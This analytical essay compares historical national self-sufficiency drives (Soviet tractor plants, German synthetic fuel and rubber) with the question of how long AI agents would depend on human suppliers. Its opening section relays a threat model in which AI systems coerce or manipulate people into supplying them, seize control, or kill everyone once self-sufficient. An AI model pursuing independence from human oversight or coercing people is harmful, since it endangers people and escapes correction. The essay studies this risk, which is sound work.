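# National self-sufficiency drives and what they show about how AI agents could stop depending on human suppliers

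## What it means to replace a supplier, and why nations are used as evidence about AI

AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. They run on chips in data centres that draw on power grids, and people build, operate and repair all of it. No AI system has come close to ending that dependence, so there is no direct evidence of how long it would last if the agents, or the companies that own them, tried to end it. But states have tried many times to stop importing what they could not make at home. Their records show how much such an attempt costs, how long it takes and which imports are hardest to give up.

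An agent that needs people has a reason to cooperate with them, whatever its goals. In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, argued that AI systems would cause their own collapse if they killed everyone before they could maintain and copy themselves without human labour, the point she calls self-sufficient AI. This gives them a reason to keep people alive and working, but a much weaker reason to treat them well. Cotra allows that AI systems might manipulate or coerce some people into supplying them, or control the world while people still did key physical jobs. So it matters how many people the systems need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the AI population. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a few coerced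 people or willing defectors would become a serious concern. Lee doubts that it will fall so far so soon. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Such a wide disagreement between two informed people suggests that neither has much evidence.

National self-sufficiency drives are a natural source of further evidence because a state is a large, organised actor trying to replace suppliers it does not control, often with a strong motive such as war, the threat of a blockade or a shortage of foreign currency. The comparison is imperfect, since AI agents could find the task harder in some ways and easier in others. A state that stopped relying on foreign workers could replace them with its own people, who already had hands, eyes and the ability to learn a trade. AI agents would have to use machines. But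 they might be able to pass on what one agent had learned by copying it, whereas the Soviet Union had to train its lathe operators one by one.

### Autarky and import substitution

Autarky means an economy doing without foreign trade, or the policy of moving towards that. Hardly any government has ended foreign trade completely. The more common policy is import substitution, which means replacing imported goods with domestic ones, usually with the help of tariffs, quotas or subsidies.

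Raúl Prebisch, the Argentine economist most closely associated with import substitution, distinguished between pursuing autarky and industrializing to make people better off. *The Rise and Fall of Import Substitution* (Irwin, 2020) quotes his warning that if autarky is the ideal, "any industry that can produce substitutes for imports is justified", however wasteful. If the aim is to make people better off, a government should stop at the point beyond which more industry lowers productivity. An actor that expects its supplier to turn hostile may not care where that point is, which is one reason wartime self-sufficiency drives look so different from peacetime ones.

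Irwin also distinguishes two senses of import substitution. One is the tendency of countries to make more of their own manufactured goods as they grow richer, with or without a plan. The other is a government's attempt to force that change by keeping imports out. Irwin cites Winston, a 1960s economist who thought it highly improbable that the two would affect growth in the same way. AI's dependence on people could shrink in either way. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip equipment to race to automate their own work because it is faster and cheaper. The number of people needed would then fall without any AI agent having set out to reduce it.

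### One tractor, four layers

A dependence has levels, and a country can escape one while remaining stuck at the next. Call each level a supply layer. For a tractor the layers are:

- the finished tractor;
- its parts and materials, such as steel, castings and engine components;
- the machines that make it, above all machine tools, which cut and shape metal;
- the know-how of the engineers and workers who can build and run those machines.

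The early Soviet Union met them roughly in that order. According to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*, the country had ordered 24,600 Fordsons, the small tractor from Henry Ford's company, by 1926. Owning the tractors was not enough to keep them running, because Ford had no service network there. *Fordson Tractor Pulling Cart, Russia, 1926*, a note on a photograph from The Henry Ford museum, describes how a Ford team came that year at the Soviet government's request to advise on maintenance, and spent four months touring the country and training technicians. Soviet officials showed the team a chart with a large number of tractor repair shops in Ukraine, but the team could not find one acceptable shop there.

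Meanwhile a Leningrad factory, Krasny Putilovets, had begun building its own Fordson in October 1924, copying the American tractor without a licence. In field tests the copy differed only slightly from the original. But Sharov, Tsench and colleagues (2024) note in *Centenary of the «Fordson-Putilovets» Tractor* that a considerable share of its components came from America at first, and that the factory began making the complicated parts itself only as it acquired the machine tools for them. They suspect that Ford didn't complain about the copying because it liked the steady orders for components. A count of finished tractors would have listed these as Soviet even while the factory was still buying parts from Ford.

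Under the First Five-Year Plan of 1928, the Soviet leadership imported whole factories so that the country could stop importing what they made. The American architect Albert Kahn designed the huge tractor plant at Stalingrad, and International Harvester supplied the design of the tractor. The Soviets still lacked the know-how to run the plant, and many of the workers had never seen an electric light before. About 380 American engineers and foremen helped to run it, but according to American Heritage, it soon had a reputation for poor quality, late delivery and mishandled machinery.

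### Why a copy is not the ability to copy

Most of what those workers lacked was tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't get from manuals or drawings, such as how a casting looks when it is about to crack or which setting stops a particular machine from drifting. An engineer can learn very little of this from a finished tractor. Even taking one apart and measuring every piece would not teach the engineer how to pour the metal so that nine castings in ten are sound.

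To build its first tractor, China needed much more than the design. In 1954 Mao Zedong complained that China could not make "a single motor car, plane, tank, or tractor". Four years later a new plant at Luoyang produced the Dongfanghong, an exact copy of the Soviet DT-54. *City of Red Tractors* (Khasnulina, 2023) follows the transfer through the contracts and interviews with workers. Soviet institutes drew up the plans, modelling them on parts of the tractor factory at Kharkiv. Soviet factories supplied equipment, and Soviet experts supervised on site. The two governments still thought it necessary to send more than 130 Chinese trainees to Kharkiv for a year, each with their own programme and supervisor. Before leaving, the trainees had months of Russian lessons, and some also practised on the assembly line of a Chinese vehicle plant.

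Lee raises the same problem for AI with a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific about how to run one machine. Cotra replies that AI developers will have trained their systems on that knowledge beforehand, since automating such work is profitable. She adds that a capable enough system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

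Lee admits that he does not know the industry well, and his "decades" is a guess. Both of Cotra's replies have parallels in the tractor plants. Training on what the experts know is roughly what the Chinese did at Kharkiv, and it worked because the supplier let them in. An agent that had not already been trained might be refused access if its suppliers distrusted it. Trial and error is closer to what happened at Stalingrad, where the workers learned on expensive imported machines and damaged many of them. AI systems may well learn from fewer mistakes than peasants new to factory work, but they would still need machines to practise on, and some would break.

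### Why self-sufficiency rates mislead

Governments often report progress as a self-sufficiency rate, the share of a country's use of a good that domestic producers supply. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. In an invented example, a country buys 1,000 tractors in a year. Factories inside its borders build 600 of them, small models at $10,000 each, and the other 400 are large imports at $40,000 each. A foreign-owned plant builds 400 of the 600. Each home-built tractor contains $6,000 worth of imported parts. Farmers now use 10,000 tractors, of which 1,500 came from domestic factories.

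| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| New tractors by number, all factories in the country | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| New tractors by value, all factories in the country | $6.0m of $22m | 27% |
| New tractors by number, domestically owned factories only | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Tractors in use, by number | 1,500 of 10,000 | 15% |
| New tractors by value, leaving out imported parts | $2.4m of $22m | 11% |
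| New tractors by value, domestically owned factories only | $2.0m of $22m | 9% |

In this invented example, a minister could announce 60% and a critic could answer 9%, and both would have calculated correctly. Real figures can also differ widely. Jessie Shen, citing the research firm IC Insights in the trade paper DIGITIMES, reported that chips made in China accounted for 16.7% of the country's chip market by value in 2021, while chips from firms headquartered there accounted for only 6.6%.

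Which rate to use depends on the danger. If the fear is that a foreign owner will shut a plant on its government's orders, the rate should be based on ownership. In a blockade, a plant on home soil has some value whoever owns it, because the state can seize the building, though perhaps not the engineers. New purchases show which way a country is heading, but its position on the day trade stops depends on the stock it already has, which here includes 8,500 foreign tractors that need foreign spare parts.

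Another weakness of rates by value is that protection alone can raise them. If a tariff allowed the invented country's factories to charge $20,000 for the same small tractor, the rate by value for all factories would rise from 27% to 43% even if they made no more tractors. Something similar but more extreme happened in Pakistan. Irwin cites a 1965 study in which many industries there had negative value added at world prices, meaning that the materials and parts going into the factory would have sold for more on the world market than the goods coming out.

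### Comparing the cases

National drives differ so much in period, politics and product that comparing them requires asking the same things of each one.

We ask how much capital it took to replace a supplier. Capital here means plant, machines and buildings and, for a country that could not make its own machines, the foreign currency to buy them. The Soviet Union earned much of that currency by exporting grain, timber and minerals, and it drove its peasants mercilessly to produce them, so a factory's price in dollars leaves out the hardship that went into buying it.

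How long it takes to replace a supplier depends on what counts as replacement. At Luoyang, the first tractor came five years after the 1953 agreement, with the Soviet Union supplying nearly everything. Steady output at a tolerable quality comes later, and the ability to design and equip such a plant for someone else comes later still. The Soviet Union reached that last stage about two decades after it built the American-designed factory at Kharkiv, with a world war in between.

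When assessing which capabilities a country gained and which it didn't, it helps to compare it with the frontier, the best technology in commercial use anywhere at the time. The frontier keeps moving while a country learns to copy an existing product. The Fordson tractor was already seven years old when production began in Leningrad.

A self-sufficiency drive can move a dependence to another layer of supply instead of ending it. This is easy to miss because the figures for finished goods can still make the drive look like a complete success. Sometimes planners intended the move. Prebisch and his colleagues at first wanted countries to stop spending scarce foreign currency on consumer goods so that they could spend it on capital goods, without cutting total imports. The United Nations commission for Latin America, which he headed, wrote in its survey for 1956 that import substitution "changes,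 rather than reduces, the demand for imports". Irwin reports that by the mid-1960s, studies of many countries had found the new industries spending a lot of foreign currency on components and machines, although the policy was supposed to save it.

A country that replaces one dependence with another still changes its position. A country that imports tractors feels an embargo by the next ploughing season. If it builds tractors with imported machine tools, it can carry on until the tools wear out, which may take years, and use that time to find another seller or learn to make the tools. It may be worse off in one respect, though, if far fewer firms sell machine tools than tractors. AI agents that ran their own power stations and data centres but still needed people to make the chips would be in much the same position, and the important figure would be how long their existing chips would last.

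## The Soviet Union buys the machines to end its imports, 1928 to 1937

In December 1920 Lenin told a congress of soviets that the sooner the country bought foreign machinery, the better its chances of economic independence from the capitalist world. From 1928 the Soviet leadership acted on this idea on a huge scale, exporting grain, timber and other raw materials to pay for Western machinery and engineering help. It used these to build an industry that could make the machines at home, then largely stopped buying them abroad. In *Russia's Economic Growth* (1934), A. P. Rozengol'ts, the commissar for foreign trade, announced that the Soviet Union no longer depended on capitalist countries for its technology. Historians disagree about whether he was reporting the success of a plan or presenting a debt crisis as a success, and about whether Soviet citizens gained anything from the policy.

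### Transplanting a factory

The Stalingrad tractor plant was a copy of International Harvester's factory in Milwaukee. The University of Michigan's *Built in the U.S.S.R. by Detroit* describes the chief construction engineer, John Calder, overseeing the work in 1929 on a plant twice the size of the original. Everything from the steel to the skylights came from the United States by ship, special train, truck and camel. The planners wanted the plant to produce 50,000 tractors a year.

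The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported in December 1933 that 18 Soviet engineers had taken a course at the Caterpillar works in America before production began at the Chelyabinsk tractor plant in the Urals. The plant's ten-ton crawler tractor followed a Caterpillar design, and thousands of modern foreign machines filled the factory. According to American Heritage, other Soviet projects copied the steel mills of Gary, Indiana (beyond the Urals), Ford's River Rouge plant (at Nizhny Novgorod), and the Muscle Shoals dam (on the Dnieper).

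Western firms sold all this willingly because the Depression had left them short of orders. According to Rozengol'ts, engineering output in some countries fell by 80 or even 90% between 1929 and 1932–33, and Soviet orders sometimes filled 70 to 80% of a plant's capacity. He put the Soviet share of the machinery exports of nine leading countries at 17% in 1928–29 and at 45 to 50% by 1932. In 1932 the Soviet Union bought 70% of the lathes and machine tools that Germany exported. But he also reported that Soviet spending on foreign equipment more than halved that year, so much of the rise in the Soviet share must have come from the loss of other buyers. A firm with idle workshops had good reason to take an order even if it would end later orders. Humans who supply AI agents might do the same if they were short of customers.

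### What the machines cost

According to Rozengol'ts, the Soviet Union imported goods worth 8.4 billion gold roubles from 1918 to 1933. Producers' goods accounted for 7 billion of this, including 3.3 billion for machinery. He also gave rounded figures for the value of imports for the largest new plants.

| Plant | Imports, millions of gold roubles |
|---|---|
| Molotov car plant, Gorky (Nizhny Novgorod) | 40 |
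| Stalingrad tractor plant | 35 |
| Dnieper hydroelectric station | 30 |
| Stalin car plant | 25 |
| Kaganovich ball-bearing plant | 20 |
| Chelyabinsk tractor plant | 20 |
| Kharkov tractor plant | 20 |

The seven sums add up to 190 million, about a tenth of the nearly 2 billion that he said the country spent on foreign equipment under the First Five-Year Plan, so most of the money went to less famous factories.

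Tractors were his best example. The country had spent more than 225 million roubles on importing them, but only 75 to 80 million on foreign equipment for the plants that made further imports unnecessary. The three tractor plants in the table account for 75 million, though the economist David Granick independently estimated 69 million. In 1931 alone, the country spent 80 million on imported tractors and spare parts, about as much as it spent on foreign equipment for all three plants. By 1933 tractor imports had fallen to 2.4 million roubles.

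But this comparison makes the plants look better than they were, because it leaves out the buildings, the labour, the Soviet materials and the machines that untrained workers ruined. An imported tractor could also plough in its first season, while a new plant took years to reach steady output.

The figures come from a political speech celebrating the party's achievements, and they do not all agree. In the text, spending on imported equipment falls by about 90%, from over 600 million roubles in 1931 to roughly 60 million in 1933. A table in the same speech has imports of machines and accessories falling from 490 million to 131 million. Adding the table's separate entries for tractors and farm machinery gives a fall of 77%, from 596 million to 136 million. Imports fell steeply on both counts. But while the table's 1931 total is close to the figure in the text, its 1933 total is more than double,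 so the country may still have been buying twice as much as Rozengol'ts suggested.

The trade and investment figures are also hard to compare because they use different roubles. Trade statistics used gold roubles, which reflected world prices at a fixed exchange rate. Domestic investment was measured in ordinary roubles, which the government printed to pay for industrialisation, so prices rose. Rozengol'ts compared the nearly 2 billion roubles of imported equipment with 50 billion roubles of domestic investment. That ratio is 4%, but the true share was higher because an ordinary rouble bought less than a gold one. How much higher can't be calculated from these two figures alone.

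### Why buy machines that make machines?

A government short of foreign currency could have bought cloth, or looms to make it. In *National Income and Its Growth* (1928), Grigory Feldman, an economist at the state planning agency Gosplan, worked out the case for buying machines that make machines instead. His model divides the economy into two sectors, and a machine installed in one cannot move to the other.

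Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, reduces the model to a few equations, which in slightly different notation are as follows. Let K₁ be the machines that make machines and K₂ the machines that make consumer goods. Each machine in the first sector makes *a* new machines a year, and each machine in the second makes *b* units of consumer goods. The planner chooses λ, the share of new machines that goes back into making machines. Then, each year:

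- output of new machines = *a*K₁
- output of consumer goods = *b*K₂
- increase in K₁ = λ*a*K₁
- increase in K₂ = (1 − λ)*a*K₁

Dividing the third line by K₁ shows that the machine-making sector grows at the rate λ*a*. Consumption can't keep growing faster than that, because this sector makes all the machines that produce consumer goods. The same limit would apply to a fully automated economy in which robots built robots.

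*Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), a teaching note, uses a value of 0.25 for *a*. Suppose we use that value, *b* is 1, and machines never wear out. The country starts with 20 machines that make machines and 80 that make consumer goods. One planner puts a fifth of new machines back into machine-making, so that sector grows by 5% a year. Another puts back four-fifths, and it grows by 20% a year.

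| Year | Consumer goods if λ = 0.2 | Consumer goods if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 102 | 87 |
| 10 | 130 | 106 |
| 15 | 166 | 152 |
| 20 | 212 | 267 |

Under the second planner, people have less to consume every year until year 17, and their total consumption since the start does not catch up until year 22.

Feldman assumed a closed economy, but importing machines can shorten the wait. The invented country makes only five new machines in its first year. If it sells grain to buy ten foreign machines and uses them all to make more machines, K₁ rises at once from 20 to 30. At 5% a year, that increase would have taken more than eight years.

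Feldman's own figures show the limits of the method. In one example, each unit of capital yields 0.485 units of output a year, so the growth rate can never exceed 48.5%, however much capital goes into machine-making. Raising the ratio of K₁ to K₂ from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the growth rate from 8.1% to 16.2%, but he thought that raising it above 2 added little. He also ranked making better use of existing plant, for example by running more shifts, above building up heavy industry. Weitzman adds that the model exaggerates how hard it is to switch capital from one use to another, since a railway can carry construction materials as easily as flour.

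Stalin did not get the strategy from Feldman, whose article appeared eleven months after the party gave priority to producers' goods in December 1927 (Kontorovich, 2013, *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization*). The reasons the leaders gave at the time were defence, independence and the building of socialism. They wanted a country that could arm itself, and Kontorovich argues that rulers had built up heavy industry for that purpose long before anyone wrote down a growth model.

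### Did the leadership mean to stop trading?

The conventional view is that Stalin imported machinery in order to end imports, and that trade fell after 1931 because the plan was working. Spulber's *Efficiency and the Rate of Growth* (1964), for example, dates the course towards autarky to December 1925. Dohan's *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934* (1976) argues instead that nobody in Moscow foresaw the collapse of trade and that events beyond the planners' control caused it.

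During the Depression, the prices of Soviet exports fell further than the prices of Soviet imports, so each shipload of grain paid for less machinery. Foreign governments were also restricting Soviet goods. In October 1930 France and Belgium began requiring special licences for several of them, and in 1930 and 1931 the United States placed temporary embargoes on Soviet lumber, matches, manganese and other goods. The Soviets had also bought a great deal of machinery on credit. Estimates of what they had to repay in 1932 run as high as 582 million roubles, about twice what Rozengol'ts said they spent on foreign equipment that year. About 625 million more fell due in 1933, about half of it to Germany.

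Dohan can point to February 1933, when the government banned imports of many types of machine that it had scheduled for import that same year. It probably would not have scheduled those imports if Soviet factories could already replace the machines. When the First Five-Year Plan began, many Soviet economists expected total imports to grow. From 1932 to 1935 most Soviet analysts denied that the new factories were meant to reduce total imports, and planners linked the cuts to falling exports and the need to repay credits. Officials presented the decline as intended only later, and Dohan notes that Western supporters of the conventional view relied mostly on Soviet works written or promoted after 1931.

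But the wish for independence was older than the debt crisis. Kontorovich quotes a party resolution of December 1927 that favoured industries able to keep the country developing during an economic blockade. This is compatible with Dohan's argument if independence is distinct from autarky. An independent country could keep growing if trade stopped, even if it would rather keep trading. Rozengol'ts denied wanting autarky and offered to consider more orders if lenders provided long-term loans at normal interest rates. Most likely, the leadership planned to be able to do without imports, and the Depression determined when it had to do so.

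This makes the Soviet timetable a poor guide to how quickly a country can replace its suppliers. The foreign currency and credit lasted roughly five years, from 1928 to 1933. Imports fell partly because the country made machines at home and partly because it went without them, and the import figures do not separate the two.

### Who paid for it

Much of the money for the machines came from the countryside. In 1927 Stalin began forcing peasants to sell grain at prices the state set, and the government then forced them into collective farms. Many slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. Farm output fell sharply, and a famine followed in 1932 and 1933. Historians' estimates of the deaths range from 5 million to 10.8 million (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024, *New Russian Economic History*). The state also deported about 2.3 million people in the 1930s as kulaks, its label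 for richer peasants. Machinery imports cannot account for all of this suffering, since the state took grain to feed the growing towns as well as for export.

Collectivisation also reduced what the country gained from its tractors. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) points out that the state had to divert resources into farm machinery to replace the many horses that had died. The state's plan for 1929/30 allowed for importing 12,000 tractors, but farms received 23,000 from abroad in 1930. Some of these tractors, and some from the new plants, must have done work that horses had done a few years earlier.

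Townspeople bore part of the burden too. *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (Harrison, 2016) calculates that output per head was 50% higher in 1940 than in 1913. Over the same period, household consumption fell from four-fifths of national spending to barely more than half. So consumption per head was about the same as before the First World War, and nearly all the extra output went into investment, the armed forces and government. Four-fifths of the growth came from 1934 to 1937, after machinery imports had collapsed. This may be because factories needed several years to start working properly, though recovery from the famine probably helped too.

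### Was it worth it?

The economic historian Robert Allen made the best-known favourable case in *Farm to Factory* (2003), arguing that Russia would have remained backward without the revolution and the five-year plans. He attributed the gain mainly to moving people and capital out of farming. In 1928 agriculture employed 87% of Soviet workers but produced only 48% of output, so the average worker outside farming produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. Zhuravskaya and colleagues calculate that moving a tenth of the workforce out of farming would have raised output by 34% if productivity in each sector had stayed the same.

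Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 19% in agriculture from 1928 to 1932 and by 33% in the rest of the economy from 1928 to 1933. They blame the seizure of grain, the exile or killing of the most capable farmers, the poor skills of peasants new to industry and the purges of engineers. They then simulate an economy that kept the obstacles and productivity trends of tsarist Russia, and compare its consumers with those under Stalin. From 1928 to 1940, Stalin's policies left consumers worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption. The generation born in 1940 gained about 16% over a lifetime, because labour and capital could by then move more easily to where they were most productive. A consumer born in 1928 who lived for ever, a standard assumption in such models, would have been 1% worse off.

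Stalin's industrial policy did not cause all of the estimated 24% loss, since 14 points come from the small stock of capital the country had in 1928, after world war, revolution and civil war. But the estimates also understate the harm, because the model leaves out political repression and has a single average consumer, which hides how much of the burden fell on the villages. The gain after 1940 also depends on assuming that the Second World War never happened.

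Cheremukhin and colleagues eventually published *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017). According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, this article compares output per head, whereas the 2013 paper also compared welfare, so the 24% and 16% are best treated as results of the earlier paper. The article still finds that productivity was poor. It attributes Soviet industrial growth mainly to the removal of the monopolies and barriers to new firms that had held back industry under the tsars. It finds no evidence that a "Big Push", in which investment in many industries at once makes each of them more productive, was a major driver of growth. Zhuravskaya and colleagues add that a tsarist economy without those monopolies would have done much better than Stalin's. However, Sergei Guriev co-wrote both the article and the survey by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, so the survey is not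 an independent assessment of the dispute.

Allen's account of Soviet industrialisation is favourable, but it is not a defence of how the state treated the peasants. He and his critics both find that the country would probably have done better by continuing the New Economic Policy, the mixed economy of the 1920s in which peasants sold their grain freely, than by collectivising. For Cheremukhin and colleagues, the size of the advantage depends on how fast productivity would have grown. At the tsarist pace the result is about the same as under Stalin, and at the pace of interwar Japan consumers gain 20%.

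### What stayed foreign

"There is not a machine we cannot manufacture," Rozengol'ts told his audience. Even if Soviet engineers could build every kind of machine, the country was far from building enough of them. According to an April 1932 census cited in the same speech, Soviet workshops had installed about 159,000 lathes since the revolution, and about 100,000 of them came from abroad. The tools the country used to make its own machines were therefore still mostly foreign, although the Soviet-made share of new lathes rose from 30% in the years before the First Five-Year Plan to 38% under it.

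Some of the largest equipment was foreign too. American firms made the 90,000-horsepower turbines for the Dnieper power station to special order, and the Soviet Union had imported a 15,000-ton press, one of the biggest in the world. The country also relied on foreign materials. In 1933, even after the cuts, it imported 47 million roubles' worth of pig iron, 22 million of non-ferrous metals and 21 million of wool. In 1937 the Soviet foreign trade journal published an article whose title called for freeing the country completely from imports of non-ferrous metals.

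The tractors remained American in design. Import statistics do not show this dependence, because the Soviets had already paid for the designs or, as with the Fordson, had simply copied the machine.

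## Synthetic fuel and rubber in Germany and the United States, 1936 to 1945

Unlike the Soviet Union in the early 1930s, Germany had plenty of machines and people who could build them. It also had the world's largest chemical company, IG Farben, but little oil and no natural rubber. Coal was plentiful, and German chemists knew how to turn it into petrol and were learning to turn it into rubber. The United States began mass-producing synthetic rubber a few years later, after Japan took the plantations of South-East Asia. Both countries built their factories within a few years, but the chemistry had taken much longer to develop.

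### Petrol from coal

Coal contains much less hydrogen than petrol, so turning coal into petrol means adding hydrogen. Krammer's *Fueling the Third Reich* (1978) describes the two processes that German industry used. In one, hydrogenation, a plant mixes ground coal into a slurry and adds hydrogen at 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure and 400 to 600°C. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, helps turn the coal into a liquid, which the plant then distils.

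The Fischer-Tropsch process first breaks the coal down completely by reacting it with steam at high temperature to give carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The gases then combine over a catalyst at about 200°C to form a synthetic crude oil. The pressure is at most 20 atmospheres, much lower than in hydrogenation. The process yields good diesel oil and wax but poor petrol. The Nazi government preferred hydrogenation mainly because it was the only process that could supply the air force with aviation petrol.

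Friedrich Bergius began work on hydrogenation in 1910, and Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch invented their process in 1923, but neither process was immediately ready for industrial use. In *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*, Stranges gives much of the credit for hydrogenation's success to Matthias Pier of IG Farben, who in the late 1920s developed sulphur-resistant catalysts and split the process into two stages. The company's engineers had also learned from making synthetic ammonia how to produce hydrogen cheaply and run large plants at high pressure.

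The synthetic petrol was still far too expensive to compete with imports. According to Krammer, it cost several times as much. The state made up the difference with tariffs and guarantees. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163* records that the duty on imported oil rose from 77 to 129 Reichsmarks (RM) a ton in April 1930, and by December 1936 the duty on petrol was RM 271. In December 1933 the new Nazi government also promised to buy IG Farben's synthetic fuel for ten years. In return, according to Evans's *The Third Reich in Power*, the company agreed to make about 300,000 tons a year.

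### The Four Year Plan

In a secret memorandum of August 1936, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler’s Confidential Memo on Autarky (August 1936)*, Hitler demanded that German fuel production be complete within 18 months and that mass production of synthetic rubber start just as urgently. He called the cost "quite irrelevant". Germany had too little foreign currency to import natural rubber for cheap tyres, so he preferred expensive ones made with German synthetic rubber.

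In the memorandum, Hitler treated domestic production as temporary relief until Germany could conquer land with the food and raw materials it lacked. *Flucht nach vorn*, a paper on the Nazi economy, notes that as early as March 1933 he had thought full autarky impossible within the country's borders.

Hermann Göring took charge of the resulting Four Year Plan. It called for ten new hydrogenation plants, costing RM 1,150 million in total, and for Germany's combined output of synthetic fuel and crude oil to grow from 1.4 million tons in 1936 to 4.3 million in 1940. By Evans's figures, the three armed services spent RM 16.8 billion in 1938, so the planned cost of the ten plants was about 7% of that year's military spending. The plants were part of what Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, calls a spectacular investment boom, which began in 1936/37 and went mainly into industries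 needed for war.

The plants soon ran short of steel, workers and private capital. The armed forces wanted the same steel and were also short of it. In July 1938 the government cut the fuel target by 15%, and output in 1940 fell about 5% short of the lower target. Germany was then producing roughly 3.5 million tons, four-fifths of the original goal, after four years instead of the planned 18 months.

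Germany could make 1.5 million tons of synthetic fuel a year in September 1939. By the spring of 1944 its plants were producing 310,000 tons a month, a rate of 3.7 million a year, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). From 1939 to 1945 hydrogenation plants supplied 18 million tons and Fischer-Tropsch plants 3 million. Synthetic fuel met about half of Germany's petroleum needs from 1940 to 1944.

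### Rubber from coal

IG Farben's synthetic rubber, Buna, took many more steps to make than petrol did. *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), which reproduces an American report on the bombed plants, sets out the process:

1. Make acetylene gas, usually by spraying water on carbide, a solid produced from coal and lime.
2. Convert the acetylene into acetaldehyde with a mercury catalyst, then into aldol, and then into butylene glycol by adding hydrogen at high pressure.
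3. Remove water from the butylene glycol to get butadiene, the main ingredient.
4. Turn some of the acetylene into ethylene and combine it with benzene from coal tar to make styrene, the second ingredient.
5. Mix butadiene and styrene to form latex, then coagulate, wash, dry and press it into sheets.

This equipment was very expensive, especially for rubber. The newest Buna plant, at Hüls near the Ruhr, cost about RM 400 million and could make 40,000 tons of rubber a year. A typical hydrogenation plant cost RM 100 million and made 150,000 tons of fuel a year. Each ton of yearly capacity therefore cost about RM 10,000 for rubber, 15 times the RM 670 for fuel. Hüls also needed 10,400 workers to run at full output. It opened in August 1940 and made 300 tons in its first month, but did not reach 4,000 tons a month until January 1943.

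Rubber fell much further behind schedule than fuel. In 1938 Germany made 5,000 tons of Buna against a target of 29,000, which covered only 5% of the rubber it used. Output rose to 96,000 tons in 1942, according to History Learning Site's *Results of the Four Year Plan*. The slow start was probably due partly to less advanced research. In 1936 Hitler had dismissed warnings that chemists had not fully settled the process, but ordering them to hurry did not solve the problem. The fuel programme faced the same steel shortage but came much closer to its target, using a process that IG Farben had been improving for a decade.

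### What Germany still imported

Some of the plan's successes depended on imported raw materials. By 1938 Germany made more aluminium than any other country, but nearly all the raw material for it came from abroad. Its steelworks needed imported metals to make high-grade alloys. Imports of iron ore rose from 4.5 million tons in 1933 to almost 21 million in 1938, because rearmament used steel faster than German mines could supply ore. Hitler had insisted on using poor German ore with 26% iron instead of Swedish ore with 45%. The Bombing Survey found that, despite considerable efforts to use its own ore, Germany relied mainly on Swedish, Norwegian and French ore throughout the war.

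Germany imported half of its mineral oil in 1939, and even its domestic fuel relied on foreign know-how. Aviation petrol needed tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. IG Farben admitted in 1944 that Germany could make it only because, shortly before the war, "the Americans had established plants for us, ready for production". A half-owned subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey had also built an aviation-fuel plant in Germany in 1938. Cutting off trade could not undo these transfers, because Germany already had the plants and the experience.

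During the war Germany obtained more oil from allied and conquered countries, above all Romania, which sent about 3 million tons of refined products a year. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* describes Romania at the end of 1943 as Germany's only source of imported petrol, and the Romanian oilfields as the main weak point on the eastern front.

The government also cut civilian fuel use. Civilians used about 200,000 tons of motor petrol a month when the war began and less than 24,000 a month in 1944. By that summer, owners had converted about 86,000 vehicles to run on gas from small burners, most of which burned wood or peat. Even so, Germany never had much fuel in reserve, according to the figures in Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, which combine aviation fuel, motor petrol and diesel.

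| Year | Supply, million tons | Consumption, million tons | Stock at year end, million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 1941 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| 1942 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 1943 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 1944 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Panzerworld, a hobby site, labels the first column "production", but the figures appear to include imports. Stocks change by roughly the gap between supply and consumption. At the 1943 rate of consumption, the stock at the end of that year would have lasted about ten weeks.

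The fuel industry was also short of workers because the army conscripted them. Foreign workers who had signed contracts often left, so officials turned to people from eastern Europe who could not leave. By September 1944 the industry was using 34,000 slave labourers, at least 30% of its workforce. IG Farben also used prisoners from Auschwitz for a Buna rubber works at nearby Monowitz. Managers there later complained to a court in Nuremberg that it had been hard to maintain production with starved and tubercular workers.

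### What bombing did to the plants

Making fuel at home protected Germany from a naval blockade, but it concentrated the supply in a few huge plants that could not move. The largest was Leuna, which covered 757 acres and employed about 33,000 people. American bombers first hit it on 12 May 1944, causing more than 250 major breaks in its steam and water pipes and power cables and stopping production at once. Several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about ten days, and the bombers returned on 28 May.

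Allied aircraft attacked Leuna 22 times over almost a year. Although only about a tenth of their bombs landed inside the plant, its output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Most of the heavy equipment survived, and *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* concludes that Leuna could have returned to 70% of normal production within months without replacing anything essential. But workers could not repair the pipes and cables faster than the bombers broke them.

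Output from all the synthetic fuel plants fell from 310,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June 1944 and 17,000 in September. The government assigned as many as 350,000 people to repair the plants and build new ones underground, but they did not finish most of the new plants in time.

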